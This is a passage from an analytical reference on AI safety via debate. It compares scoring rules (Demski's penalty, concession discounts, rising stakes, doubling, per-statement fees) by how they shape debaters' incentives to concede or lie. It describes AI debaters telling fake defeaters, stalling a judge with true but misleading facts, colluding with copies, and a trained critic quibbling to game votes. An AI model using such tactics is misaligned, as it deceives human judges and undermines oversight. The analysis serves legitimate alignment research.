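In his exchange with Shah, Demski accepted that an honest equilibrium existed but called it "extremely weak". He wrote that the second debater would be equally happy to lie, because lying starts a back-and-forth that is a tie on average. This is right if both debaters have given the same true answer and would otherwise draw, since a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. But if a concession counts as a loss, Demski's view is too favorable to zero-sum scoring, because an even chance of winning is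 then much better than conceding, and honest play by both debaters is not an equilibrium.

The later guarantees from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues can hold despite this weakness, because lies that never change the verdict do not affect them.

The weakness matters more in training. Shah had pointed out that lying to avoid conceding makes sense only against an honest opponent, because a dishonest one can be refuted honestly. Demski saw that this almost made honesty evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative could displace it once nearly everyone had adopted it. But he found that it could be displaced by debaters that argue honestly until beaten, then lie where an honest debater would concede. Such a debater does no worse than an honest one if its lies always fail, so nothing removes it from the population, and it does better if they occasionally succeed.

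A small calculation, again this reference's own, shows how strong the pressure to keep arguing is. Suppose some debaters, called conceders, stop when they have no honest point left, while others, called clingers, start lying. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Each debater has the losing side half the time, and a clinger with the losing side still wins with probability q. Debaters of the same type average 0 against each other. When a clinger meets a conceder, the clinger wins whenever it has the better side and a fraction q of the other debates, so it averages q and the conceder averages −q. If q = 0.1, a lone clinger among conceders averages 0.1 and a lone conceder among clingers averages −0.1, while the rest of the group averages close to 0 in both cases. Clingers outscore conceders by q whatever the mix, so lying keeps spreading until no conceders are left.

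Any chance that the debate stops early, the opponent misses the refutation, or the judge fails to follow it can make q positive. Kovařík and Carey expect imperfect debaters who are losing to complicate the debate on purpose to make its outcome more random, as human players do in Go. Equilibrium arguments give little protection against such behavior. In *When Debate Fails*, an experiment with the prover-estimator protocol, trained debaters settled into degenerate strategies even though the rewards matched the theory.

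Prolonging a lost argument may also make debate harder to combine with other safety methods. Demski imagined a tool that could look inside a neural network and detect an intention to deceive, which developers would want to penalise. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, however, the second debater is expected to find a plausible lie, and Demski feared that the penalty would stop training from making progress. A beaten debater could escape the penalty by conceding, so the tool might well stop the lies. But debates would then be short, and the first debater would get less practice at refuting lies.

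### Feature debate

A losing debater can also profit from prolonging a debate without saying anything false. The clearest demonstration is feature debate, the model that Kovařík and Carey built to study how accurate debates are. It has five main assumptions:

- The world consists of an endless list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The question asks for the value of some function of these features, also from 0 to 1.
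- Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and chance decides who argues first.
- In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one new feature, so the judge learns 2N in all.
- The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal. Its final estimate is the average value of the function, given what it has learned.
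- A debater's reward is the distance between the estimate and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between the estimate and its own answer.

The debaters cannot misreport a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by letting the judge check one feature per debate, so an opponent could expose any false report.

Their first result is that optimal debate finds the exact truth if the answer depends on at most N features, where N is the number each debater can reveal, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant by itself. With one more relevant feature, the guarantee disappears. Suppose the answer is 1 if N + 1 features all have the value 1, and 0 otherwise. All of them do have the value 1, but the judge initially thinks this virtually impossible. The honest debater can reveal only N of them, and its opponent reveals irrelevant features, so the judge ends with an estimate of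 0, the largest possible error. If the question is instead whether an odd number of N + 1 yes-or-no features are "yes", the judge's estimate stays at one half until it has seen them all. With one still hidden, the average error is one half.

Accuracy improves more gradually if some features matter much less than others. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. If the answer can vary by at most L, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. With L = 1, the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/32 after 25.

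### Stalling with true statements

Kovařík and Carey construct a stalling tactic from a problem and a fix that are both too unlikely to affect the judge's estimate at first. If a debater reveals the problem, the estimate collapses, and the opponent has to use a turn to reveal the fix.

The numbers in this example are invented. The question is whether an old boat is seaworthy, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is seaworthy if the hull, the engine and the pumps are all sound, and the judge gives each an even chance of being sound. There is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the manufacturer recalled this model because of a faulty propeller shaft. A recall makes the boat unseaworthy unless a boatyard has replaced the shaft, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance too. In fact everything is sound, the manufacturer did recall the model, and a boatyard did replace the shaft. The debate has three rounds,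 and the honest debater speaks last.

| Turn | Debater | Feature revealed | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dishonest | The recall | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Honest | The new shaft | 0.125 |
| 3 | Dishonest | The colour of the seats | 0.125 |
| 4 | Honest | The sound hull | 0.25 |
| 5 | Dishonest | The previous owner's name | 0.25 |
| 6 | Honest | The sound engine | 0.5 |

The honest debater runs out of turns before it can mention the pumps. The estimate is equally far from both answers, so each debater gets 0. Without the recall, the honest debater would have revealed all three sound parts, brought the estimate to 1 and earned the full reward. The dishonest debater turned a certain loss into a draw with one true but misleading statement. A second problem of the same kind would use up another turn, leave the estimate at 0.25 and give the dishonest debater a clear win. The tactic works even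 better if the fix has several parts, since one objection then uses up several of the honest debater's turns.

Speaking last gives the dishonest debater no extra advantage here. If the order were reversed, the honest debater would have to reveal the new shaft before anyone mentioned a recall, because its opponent could otherwise bring up the recall in the final turn. Revealing the shaft would use up the same turn and leave the estimate at 0.5. The honest debater needs a fourth round.

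In other feature debates, the last speaker decides the outcome. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten features have the value 1. The judge thinks each has a 1% chance of being 1, but all ten are. Each time a debater reveals one of them, the judge goes from nearly certain of one answer to nearly certain of the other. In a two-round debate, the last speaker can always leave the judge's estimate within 0.1 of its preferred answer, 0 or 1, by revealing either another of the ten or something irrelevant, and neither debater has to say anything false.

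Kovařík and Carey suggest using the effect of turn order as a warning sign. If swapping the debaters' order changes the judge's final estimate under optimal play by δ, at least one optimal answer is wrong by δ/2 or more. A change from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, means that some optimal answer is off by at least 0.2. A large effect is therefore good evidence that a debate is not tracking the truth, but finding no effect is not evidence that the judge's estimate is accurate. In the boat example, the estimate is 0.5 in either order and the correct answer is 1, so developers who tested only for order effects would miss the stalling.

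### When a losing debater cannot catch up

Stalling works because one fact can cancel another. It fails when each argument has a fixed weight regardless of what else the judge has heard, as when someone adds up independent pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey show that in this case the order of turns makes no difference and there is a single optimal answer.

The judge can also end such a debate early. If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, each of a debater's remaining arguments can weigh no more than their latest one. Suppose one side leads by 4 units of evidence, the other side's latest argument was worth 0.5, and four rounds remain. The trailing side can add at most 2 more units, which is too few to change the winner, so the judge can stop the debate. But the judge has to know that the evidence is independent, and a debater hoping to prolong the debate would claim that it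 is not.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) uses the number of true arguments available to each side to decide the winner. In its example, a politician asks two economists whether increases in the minimum wage have usually raised or lowered productivity. Each economist submits four historical cases, and the politician checks them all. An economist who submits a false case loses immediately. Both sides can find four true cases, so the politician can't choose a winner by counting the cases submitted. But if one side has 32 true cases to choose from and the other has 8, the first has far more freedom in which cases it submits. The politician can detect this with an arbitrary rule, such as favouring cases from countries with seven letters in their names.

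A more systematic rule ranks all possible sets of four cases at random, announces the ranking, and awards the win to whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets and the one with 8 can form only 70, so the weaker side wins about 0.2% of the time. If each economist submitted a single case, the weaker side would win 20% of the time.

Under this design, a debater with few honest points gains nothing by prolonging the debate, because both sides submit their arguments once, at the same time, and the politician can verify everything. The design depends on Heckett and Conitzer's explicit assumption that the side that ought to win has more true arguments available. In the boat example, the honest side could tell the whole truth in four statements. A rule that favoured the side with more arguments would not help it if its opponent had a longer list of defects,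 all repaired long ago.

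## Can a penalty for refuted arguments make debaters concede?

A beaten debater keeps arguing because one more lie carries no penalty, or a penalty no larger than what the lie earned. The scoring rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* is meant to make the penalty for a refuted lie larger than what the lie earned.

1. One debater opens with a proposal.
2. The two debaters take turns. The debate may stop at random after any turn, and it also stops when neither side has more to say.
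3. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement on the assumption that nobody will defeat it.
4. If the statement seems to defeat the previous argument decisively, its speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2.
5. Conceding scores 0, and so does saying something unconvincing.
6. The points add up over the whole debate.

### Why the points add up, and why they are unequal

Demski wanted an incentive for honesty at every step, which a single verdict at the end cannot provide. With a running score, a debater loses another two points for each exposed lie. A debater on −6 can also gain or lose exactly as much from its next statement as a debater on 0, so an earlier lie gives it no reason to lie again.

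Demski made the loser of each argument lose more points than the winner gains, because adding up points is not enough when each defeat only moves one point from the loser to the winner. The table applies his rule to the kitten debate and includes the lie about Sally's allergy that the second debater could tell instead of conceding.

| Turn | Statement | First debater's total | Second debater's total |
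|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First: buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second: you may have to move, so buy donuts | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | First: Sally would take the kitten | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Second: Sally is allergic to cats (false) | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | First: Sally has kept cats for years | −2 | −2 |

If the second debater concedes after turn 3, it finishes on −1. If it lies, it finishes on 0 if the debate stops immediately and on −2 if the first debater gets to reply. With a one-in-ten chance of stopping, lying gives an average score of −1.8, which is 0.8 points worse than conceding. With one point each way, the same lie would have been 0.1 points better than conceding.

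The penalty works only if debates usually continue after each turn. If the debate had a 50% chance of ending after each turn, the lie would always earn 1 point but lose 2 points half the time. Its average payoff would be zero, so the second debater would have no reason to prefer conceding.

### How large should the penalty be?

Demski chose 1 and 2 without working out which other numbers would do. A short calculation gives the general condition. Let a convincing defeater earn a points and cost the other side b points. As before, p is the chance that the debate stops after a turn, and r is the chance that the opponent refutes a fake defeater if play continues. A fake defeater then earns, on average,

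a − b(1 − p)r,

which is negative when (1 − p)r is greater than a/b.

The rule must also leave honest debaters willing to speak. Suppose one of them refutes a lie, and the liar answers with a convincing fake reply with chance f. The honest refutation earns, on average,

a − b(1 − p)f,

which is positive when (1 − p)f is less than a/b. Both conditions hold together only if

(1 − p)f < a/b < (1 − p)r.

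This analysis covers only one reply, but if the chances are the same on every turn, including later turns changes neither answer. A debater whose lie has failed can either concede without losing more points or tell another lie, which loses points on average, so later turns cannot make the first lie worthwhile.

When a equals b, the ratio is 1. Any chance of an early stop keeps (1 − p)r below 1, so equal points never deter a fake defeater.

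With p = 0.1 and Demski's points, the ratio is 0.5, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.56. Fake defeaters lose points if opponents expose more than 56% of them, and honest refutations gain points if fewer than 56% of them meet a convincing fake reply. The next table shows the effect of different penalties if a defeater still earns 1 point, opponents expose 90% of fakes, and 30% of honest refutations meet a fake reply.

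| Penalty for a defeat | Threshold for r and f | Average from a fake defeater | Average from an honest refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.37 | −1.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.28 | −2.24 | −0.08 |

Any penalty between about 1.2 and 3.7 works here. A penalty of 4 deters liars most strongly, but it also makes honest debaters better off saying nothing.

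A developer who doesn't know in advance how r and f vary between topics would have to set one penalty for all of them. Suppose that on another topic opponents expose only 25% of fakes, perhaps because the evidence is hard to explain. Deterring those fakes requires a penalty above 4.4, which would stop honest debaters on the first topic from arguing, so no single penalty works for both topics.

Demski reached a similar condition informally. A debater that faces a lie risks 2 points to gain 1, so it should speak only if its refutation is more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. Roughly, lying "had better be more than twice as hard as telling the truth". This matches the calculation, in which the dishonest reply to a refutation that is certain to convince the judge must succeed less than half the time, or less than 56% of the time when the chance of an early stop is included.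 Demski added that lies differ in difficulty, so a general argument would need the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. He called this "sketchy math", and the condition is demanding. If lies and refutations are equally likely to succeed, neither is worth the risk, and both debaters prefer to stay quiet, whichever of them is lying.

### When the honest debater stays silent

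In Demski's version of the kitten debate, the second debater concedes after turn 3 and both debaters finish on −1. If it had conceded right after the first proposal, both would have finished on 0. Each time a debater changes the judge's mind by defeating an argument, it gains one point and its opponent loses two. Their combined score therefore falls by one with each defeat, and is highest when neither debater objects to anything.

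An early concession does no harm if the opening proposal is good. But suppose the first debater recommends putting the $100 into an investment scheme that both debaters know is a fraud. The second debater expects that if it objects, the first will falsely reply that the regulator has approved the scheme, and the judge will believe it. The second debater would then gain 1 point for objecting but probably lose 2, whereas it would lose no points by conceding. So it concedes, and the judge hears no objection to the fraud.

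Shah's main criticism of the rule was that the first debater can open with a dishonest argument and the second will concede, because the first would give a dishonest reply even to an honest defeater. He thought this worse than anything that happens under zero-sum scoring, where the second debater loses if it says nothing. Demski answered that this was "really bad" and accepted that the chance of an opponent finding and using a dishonest defeater would have to stay below 50% in all cases, which he called a high bar.

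The silence also weakens the deterrent, because the opponent's chance of refuting a lie depends on its willingness to try as well as its ability. An opponent that could expose 90% of fakes, but expects a fake reply to 70% of its refutations, loses 0.26 points on average by speaking. If it stays silent, the fake that should have lost the liar 0.62 points earns a full point. Demski noted that the effect can favor either side. Honest debaters can refute lies without worrying about retaliation when lying is hard and few attempt it, but liars can continue with little risk when refuting is hard and few attempt that.

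Demski hoped that a liar whose first argument had been refuted would not risk a second refutation by replying, which would let the honest debater speak safely. Shah asked what justified assuming that the debaters were already honest enough for this. Demski said he had no reason to think the assumption was reasonable, and that it was just what people usually try to argue about debate.

### More than one equilibrium

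These expectations can sustain themselves. Suppose p is 0.1 and, in the worst case, every statement has a convincing reply that the debaters can find. In one equilibrium, both debaters attack lies and concede to truths. Refuting a lie earns 1 point because the liar then concedes. Attacking a truth earns 1 point but then loses 2 nine times out of ten, for an average of −0.8. Honesty is strictly better at each of these decisions.

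In another equilibrium, one debater attacks everything its opponent says and the opponent always concedes. Each attack earns the attacker a point because it goes unanswered. The conceding debater would average −0.8 if it objected, because the attacker would reply. Neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour, even though the attacker may be lying throughout. The scoring rule favours neither equilibrium, as Shah's impossibility argument implies for this case.

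Demski compared the game, when fake defeaters are always available, to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by harming the other, but both end up worse off if both do it. In debate, a player can gain one point by making its opponent lose two. Unlike in the usual repeated version, debaters take turns and can resign at any time to stop their losses. A debater that doubts its opponent's honesty may therefore sensibly resign as soon as possible, which makes it hard to design training that reaches the honest equilibrium.

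Developers would also find it hard to tell which equilibrium they had reached, because frightened debaters concede just as quickly as honest ones.

Short debates give debaters little practice, which matters more under this rule because the deterrent depends entirely on their skill at refuting fake arguments. If lying became rare, r might fall below 56%, and lying would become advantageous again. Demski did not expect early resignations to slow training much, since the second debater has reason to speak whenever the first plays badly. But this holds only if the second debater expects its objection to survive the reply.

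One fix is to require each debater to give at least one answer before it may concede, which would also give the judge two answers to compare. Demski saw that this could force the second debater to lie when the first had already given a very good answer, so he preferred to let the second debater concede without answering.

### The case for zero-sum rewards

Before Demski wrote *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Vojtěch Kovařík, who co-created feature debate, had argued that debate needs fully adversarial rewards. The essay quotes his example of a debater that notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing out the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík says the debater should point it out if a confused judge declares a draw, but should keep quiet if the rules make both debaters lose when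 the judge is confused.

The numbers bear this out if the 5% applies to debates in which the judge is not confused. Suppose the two sides start level, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Saying nothing is then worth 0. If the debater points out the flaw, it wins 55% of the remaining nine-tenths of debates and loses 45% of them, which is worth 0.09 when confusion means a draw. When confusion means that both lose, the same disclosure is worth −0.01. (If the 5% were a rise in the overall chance of winning, confusion included, the debater would gain by speaking under either rule.)

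Kovařík concluded more generally that any departure from zero-sum rewards is likely to give debaters a choice between exposing each other's flaws and protecting their total reward. He suggested testing a proposed rule by imagining the debaters as greedy and very clever people, and being wary if the rule gave them a conflict of interest.

Demski replied that the example counts against penalising unclear debates, which his rule does not do. He granted that the wider worry was relevant to his game outside the honest equilibrium. Under a zero-sum rule, two copies of one model always average 0 against each other, so they can't raise their average by going easy on each other. Under Demski's rule they can, as in the kitten example, where they average −1 each after two defeats and 0 if they never object. A training method that rewarded the copies for their joint score would teach them not to object.

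A commenter on the essay called this collusion and said it was the standard argument against non-zero-sum debate. Demski thought the objection treated the training process too much like a person. His answer relied on myopic training, which rewards each statement only for its immediate effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player trained this way learns to betray its partner, because betrayal brings a higher reward in each round whatever the partner does, and the long-run benefits of cooperation don't count towards the reward. Similarly, a debater whose reward depended only on the judge's reaction to its statement and on the next reply would expose a lie to win the point, and would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. Demski accepted that some training methods would not work like this, and said developers should avoid them. A trained model might also develop its own goals and collude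 to pursue them, but he regarded that as a general problem for which debate would need outside help.

His answer works against collusion in the strict sense, where debaters spare each other now in return for leniency later. It works less well when an honest debater fears retaliation, because myopic training still counts the opponent's next reply. A debater that expects a convincing fake reply more than 56% of the time therefore still learns to say nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, betrayal is the better move whatever the other player does, but under Demski's rule, exposing a lie is better than silence only if the liar is unlikely to reply convincingly.

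Incremental scoring has a separate benefit in training. Demski wanted debaters to respond honestly to the current state of the debate rather than manoeuvre for a later advantage. If the next reply settles the reward for each argument, debaters have little reason to plan ahead. For example, they would have no reason to save their best lie for the final turn.

### Later work on both sides

Most later debate research has kept the rewards opposed, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as a two-player zero-sum game. An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how such rewards can affect concessions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker AI judge. They sampled the judge eight times for each solution and rewarded each side with its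 share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. One habit was picking at ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real. This seldom won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few. Each vote was worth 0.125, while conceding to a correct solution would usually earn close to nothing, so the reward favoured quibbling. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned the same behaviour whether it was instructed to be honest or to make the strongest case against the solution. The solver's accuracy held up, so a critic that won't concede can still be useful, but the experiment supports Demski's view that opposed rewards train debaters not to concede.

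The same team briefly tried allowing draws, which removes some of the pressure to keep arguing. Those preliminary runs did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse. They did not test Demski's rule, because a draw lets a debater avoid a loss, while his rule adds a penalty for a refuted argument. They do suggest that making the debate less competitive has drawbacks.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct recent argument against zero-sum rewards in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*. They model competitive debate as cheap talk, a game in which players can send any message, true or false, without penalty. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer, so competition alone does not guarantee that the judge learns anything. They propose rewarding both debaters for how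 much their messages reveal about the correct answer. In their theory, this collaborative version does at least as well as the competitive one and sometimes better.

This ranking arises partly because Chen and colleagues judge competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and collaborative debate by its best. Their collaborative reward also depends on how informative a message is about the correct answer, which a developer cannot measure directly without knowing that answer. In their experiments, they prompted existing models to compete or collaborate, but did not train them on either reward.

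In the experiments, pairs of models looked for errors in another model's work, and the researchers scored them on a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone. Collaborative debate was the only form of debate that beat the better model on average. The competing debaters often invented evidence and made overconfident claims. But the collaborating models were following a prompt and had no reward at stake, so these results do not address Kovařík's worry about what debaters would learn in training.

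### Demski's retraction

Demski abandoned most of his case for the penalty during his exchange with Shah. He had introduced it to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but he accepted that it cannot help if the lies never run out and that the honest debater wins without it if they run out in time. He then tried defending the penalty as an aid to training, assuming that lies exist but are hard to find. He saw that this assumption should itself give another reason why a debater cannot lie forever. In a note he added to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he conceded that he had not given much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring, and in the comments he wrote that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for the penalty to be useful.

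He may have conceded slightly too much. The exchange was mostly about which answer wins, and the penalty adds little there, but it can still affect whether a beaten debater concedes. Suppose a debater has three fake defeaters left, the debate has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each turn, and the opponent refutes every fake unless the debate ends first. Under a win-or-lose rule, the debater has about a one-in-four chance of winning if it uses its fakes and no chance if it concedes. Under Demski's rule, it loses 0.8 points on average for each fake it uses, so it does better to concede at once. The truth usually wins under either rule because the debater has few fakes left, but only the penalty gives it a reason to stop using them.

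This benefit depends on honest debaters being willing to speak, which requires convincing replies to true refutations to be fairly rare. It also requires a penalty that suits the values of r and f, which developers would have to estimate and which would change as the debaters improved. The penalty deters liars because a refuted lie loses more points than it earned. Making each defeat in a debate worth more than the one before would have the same effect, while still allowing one debater's loss to equal the other's gain.

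## Can a scoring rule stay zero-sum and still make arguing on unprofitable?

Demski thought that some zero-sum rule might stop a beaten debater from continuing to argue, but he had not found one. Possible rules include a smaller loss for conceding, stakes that rise during the debate, and a penalty for each statement. Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is cited. They assume that debaters maximise their average reward and, as in the earlier example, that the debate has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each turn.

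### A discount for conceding

Suppose a debater that concedes pays its opponent C, while a debater that argues to the end and loses pays L. The opponent receives whatever the loser pays, so the rule is zero-sum. If a beaten debater has a chance w of winning, it averages wL − (1 − w)L by arguing on and −C by conceding. Arguing on is better only if

w > (1 − C/L)/2.

With C = 0.6 and L = 1, the threshold is 20%. If C equals L, as under ordinary win-or-lose scoring, the threshold is zero, so the debater should argue on however small its chance of winning.

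The chance of winning depends on how many fake defeaters the debater has left. The next table combines the last-word chances calculated earlier with this threshold. Its last column shows a drawback of the discount. Suppose a debater opens with a lie, wins 1 if its opponent misses it, and otherwise concedes and loses C, the amount shown in the table. If opening with the truth would lead to a draw, lying is the better opening when the chance that the opponent misses the lie exceeds C/(1 + C).

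| Fakes left | Chance of winning by arguing on | Highest C that deters it | Chance of slipping through at which an opening lie pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Unlimited | 0.53 | None | – |

When conceding carries the full penalty of 1, an opening lie needs a 50% chance of going uncaught to be worthwhile. Reducing the penalty enough to make a debater with ten fake arguments concede would also make it worthwhile to open with a lie that 90% of opponents catch. If the debater has unlimited fake arguments, arguing on is worth more than conceding even when conceding carries no penalty.

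The formula also assumes that the debater must choose once between conceding and arguing to the end. If the penalty for conceding stays at 0.6 throughout, a debater with one fake can try it and concede afterwards. It wins 1 if the debate stops after the lie (10%), loses 1 if the debate stops after the refutation (9%), and otherwise concedes and loses 0.6 (81%). That averages −0.48, which is better than the −0.6 from conceding immediately. A fixed penalty for conceding therefore doesn't deter even a debater with a single fake from trying it.

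The penalty for conceding has to rise with each turn. For a debater with three fake arguments, penalties of 0.4, 0.55, 0.75 and finally 1 are enough, because at every point trying another fake loses more on average than conceding. But the judge can't tell which turns were honest, so the penalty also rises while the debater is making good arguments. If the debater runs out of honest points when the penalty has already reached 0.75 and still has three fakes, it will use them, because arguing on scores about −0.51 on average, while conceding scores −0.75.

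A discount also makes some honest debaters concede. Suppose an honest debater's case is hard to explain and has a 15% chance of convincing the judge. The debater averages −0.7 by arguing and −0.6 by conceding, so it concedes, and the true answer's chance of winning falls from 15% to zero. A dishonest debater with the same 15% chance also concedes, which raises the true answer's chance from 85% to 100%. These effects are equal in size, so the discount improves the judge's accuracy only if most of the debaters that concede are defending false answers. In fields where false answers are usually easier to defend, it would make the verdicts less accurate.

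### Rising stakes

A developer could make each exchange worth k times the one before, instead of changing how many points a debater loses by conceding. A convincing defeater takes points from the opponent, and the reply to it takes back k times as many. With k = 2, the debate about the $100 bill goes as follows if the second debater lies about Sally's allergy.

| Turn | Statement | Points at stake | First debater's total | Second debater's total |
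|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Second: you may have to move, so buy donuts | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | First: Sally would take the kitten | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Second: Sally is allergic to cats (false) | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| 5 | First: Sally has kept cats for years | 8 | 5 | −5 |

The debaters' totals always add up to zero. After turn 3, the second debater can concede and finish with −1. If it lies, it finishes with 3 one time in ten and −5 the rest of the time, for an average of −4.2.

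The condition for deterring fakes without silencing honest debaters is the same as for Demski's penalty, with 1/k in place of a/b:

(1 − p)f < 1/k < (1 − p)r.

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.3 as before, k can be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.7, the same range as the penalty. Within that range, a beaten debater does strictly better by conceding than by lying, which is the incentive Demski wanted from a zero-sum rule.

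Under rising stakes, unlike under Demski's penalty, two copies of a model have nothing to gain by sparing each other, because their joint score is always zero. However, the fear of retaliation remains.

A liar with many fakes can exploit this. Suppose it has just told a lie worth 4 points, and its next fake would succeed 70% of the time. The honest debater would gain 8 points by refuting the lie but would then lose 16 with probability 0.63, for an average loss of about 2 points. It therefore concedes, and the liar keeps its 4 points. Raising the stakes doesn't change this choice if the debaters care only about average reward, but it could matter more if training has made the honest debater wary of large losses.

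The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is a published precedent for growing rewards in a zero-sum debate. The available reward grows each round by a factor ρ, which measures how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. In one of their examples, ρ is 4 when two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the conclusion follows the majority.

The growing stakes protect an honest prover from an estimator that gives consistent but false probabilities. The prover may lose points for several rounds by contradicting those probabilities. Eventually the estimator gives a truthful estimate or the debate reaches a question that a human answers directly, and the prover can then win more than it has lost. The protocol has a fixed number of rounds and ends with human judgment, so a debater can't prolong it in the hope of a lucky stop. It therefore supports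 using growing stakes to reward honesty, but it doesn't test whether they make a beaten debater concede.

### Noisy rewards

Growing stakes make it harder to learn from the rewards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of depth d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can change the reward by up to 1. Suppose the reward varies between debates with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even after averaging over about four million debates, the typical error would be as large as the guaranteed payoff. An honest prover may earn more than this, but the proof doesn't guarantee a payoff large enough to detect easily during training.

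The problem is similar when each new defeater doubles the stake. The eleventh exchange is worth 1,024 points, slightly more than the previous ten combined, so a single mistake by the judge there outweighs everything the debaters did earlier. If both sides always have a convincing reply, the average stake is infinite. Each turn has a 90% chance of leading to another with twice the stake, so each turn contributes 1.8 times as much to the average as the one before.

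Capping the stakes would make the average finite, but at the cap the reply is worth no more than the lie, so lying is no longer deterred. With r = 0.9, a fake told at the cap earns an average of 19% of the stake. A debater with four more fakes to use at the cap also makes a small profit from the lie just below it, although that lie alone would lose points. The cap therefore has to be high enough that liars run out of fakes before they reach it, but a high cap brings back the noise.

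### The doubling cube

The doubling rule in backgammon shows how a voluntary increase in the stakes would affect concessions. Before a turn, a player may offer to double the stake. The opponent either folds and pays the current stake, or plays on at twice the stake and gains the sole right to make the next double. *Optimal Doubling in Backgammon* (Keeler and Spencer, 1975) works out when to double and when to fold.

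In the simplest case, nobody can double again. A player that folds loses 1, while a player that accepts with a chance w of winning averages 2w − 2(1 − w), so accepting is better if w is above 25%. The concession formula gives the same threshold, because a player loses half as much by folding as by playing on and losing.

The right to double again lowers the threshold for accepting a double. Keeler and Spencer consider a game in which each player's chance of winning changes gradually, without jumps. A player that accepts a double at 20% has a one-in-four chance of climbing to 80% before falling to zero. If it reaches 80%, it doubles, the opponent folds, and the player collects 2; otherwise it loses 2. The average is −1, the same as folding, so the threshold is 20%.

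In a debate, one convincing reply can reverse the judge's opinion, so a debater's chance of winning can jump. Such jumps move the threshold for folding back towards 25%. In Keeler and Spencer's simulation of a backgammon endgame, where a single throw of the dice can shift the odds, players should fold at between 21% and 24%, and the threshold is highest closest to the end.

A doubling option would make whichever side is ahead more likely to win. Suppose a liar has an 80% chance of convincing the judge and offers to double the stakes. The honest debater averages −1.2 by accepting and −1 by folding, so it folds, and the judge never hears the rest of a true argument that would have won one time in five. An honest debater with the same lead could also make a liar fold. As with the concession discount, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the truth is ahead. Unlike the discount, doubling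 lets a liar with many fakes choose when to force the decision.

Players who double too eagerly can make the expected result impossible to define. In one of Keeler and Spencer's examples, one player doubles at an 80% chance of winning and the other at only 30%, and both accept every double. The expected gains and expected losses are then both infinite. They also show that a player can make its average profit against a sufficiently reckless doubler as large as it likes by trading doubles to raise the stakes and then returning to sound play. They call this dangerous because the opponent might learn to play properly while the stakes are enormous. Debaters that improve during training would create this risk. Limiting the number of doubles keeps the expected result finite and changes the best strategy very little.

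Some online systems for settling factual disputes use growing bonds instead. Anyone who challenges the current answer must put down a larger deposit than the last, and the losing side forfeits its deposits. This discourages frivolous challenges, but it can also exclude an honest challenger with limited money. If the bonds start at 1 and double each time, an honest participant with 100 units can post 2, 8 and 32, but not the 128 needed to answer the next lie. A debater in training has no bank balance, so it has this problem only if the rules give it a fixed budget of points.

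### A fee for each statement

Another way to discourage long debates is to transfer c points from the speaker to its opponent for each statement, which keeps the rule zero-sum. But these penalties mostly cancel, because the opponent gives back c points when it replies. A liar ends up with a net penalty only if the debate stops right after its lie, which is also the only case in which the lie wins. The lie then turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1, so c has to exceed 2 to deter it. An honest opponent also gains at most 2 by refuting the lie and turning a loss into a win, so a penalty that large would deter the refutation too.

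The fee works much better if it is refunded to the winner. The loser then loses 1 point, plus c for each statement it has made since the opening. If a beaten debater with no fees so far argues for one more turn instead of conceding, it gains 2 if it wins and loses another c if it doesn't, so it should argue on only if its chance of winning exceeds c/(2 + c). A fee of 0.5 gives a threshold of 20%, the same as a concession discount with C = 0.6. The debater also loses more by conceding later than by conceding now, so it can't try a lie and then concede on the original terms.

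This advantage shrinks in longer debates. If each side has already made m statements, both have fees at risk, and one more lie could win back the debater's own fees and collect the opponent's. The threshold falls to

c/(2 + 2cm + c).

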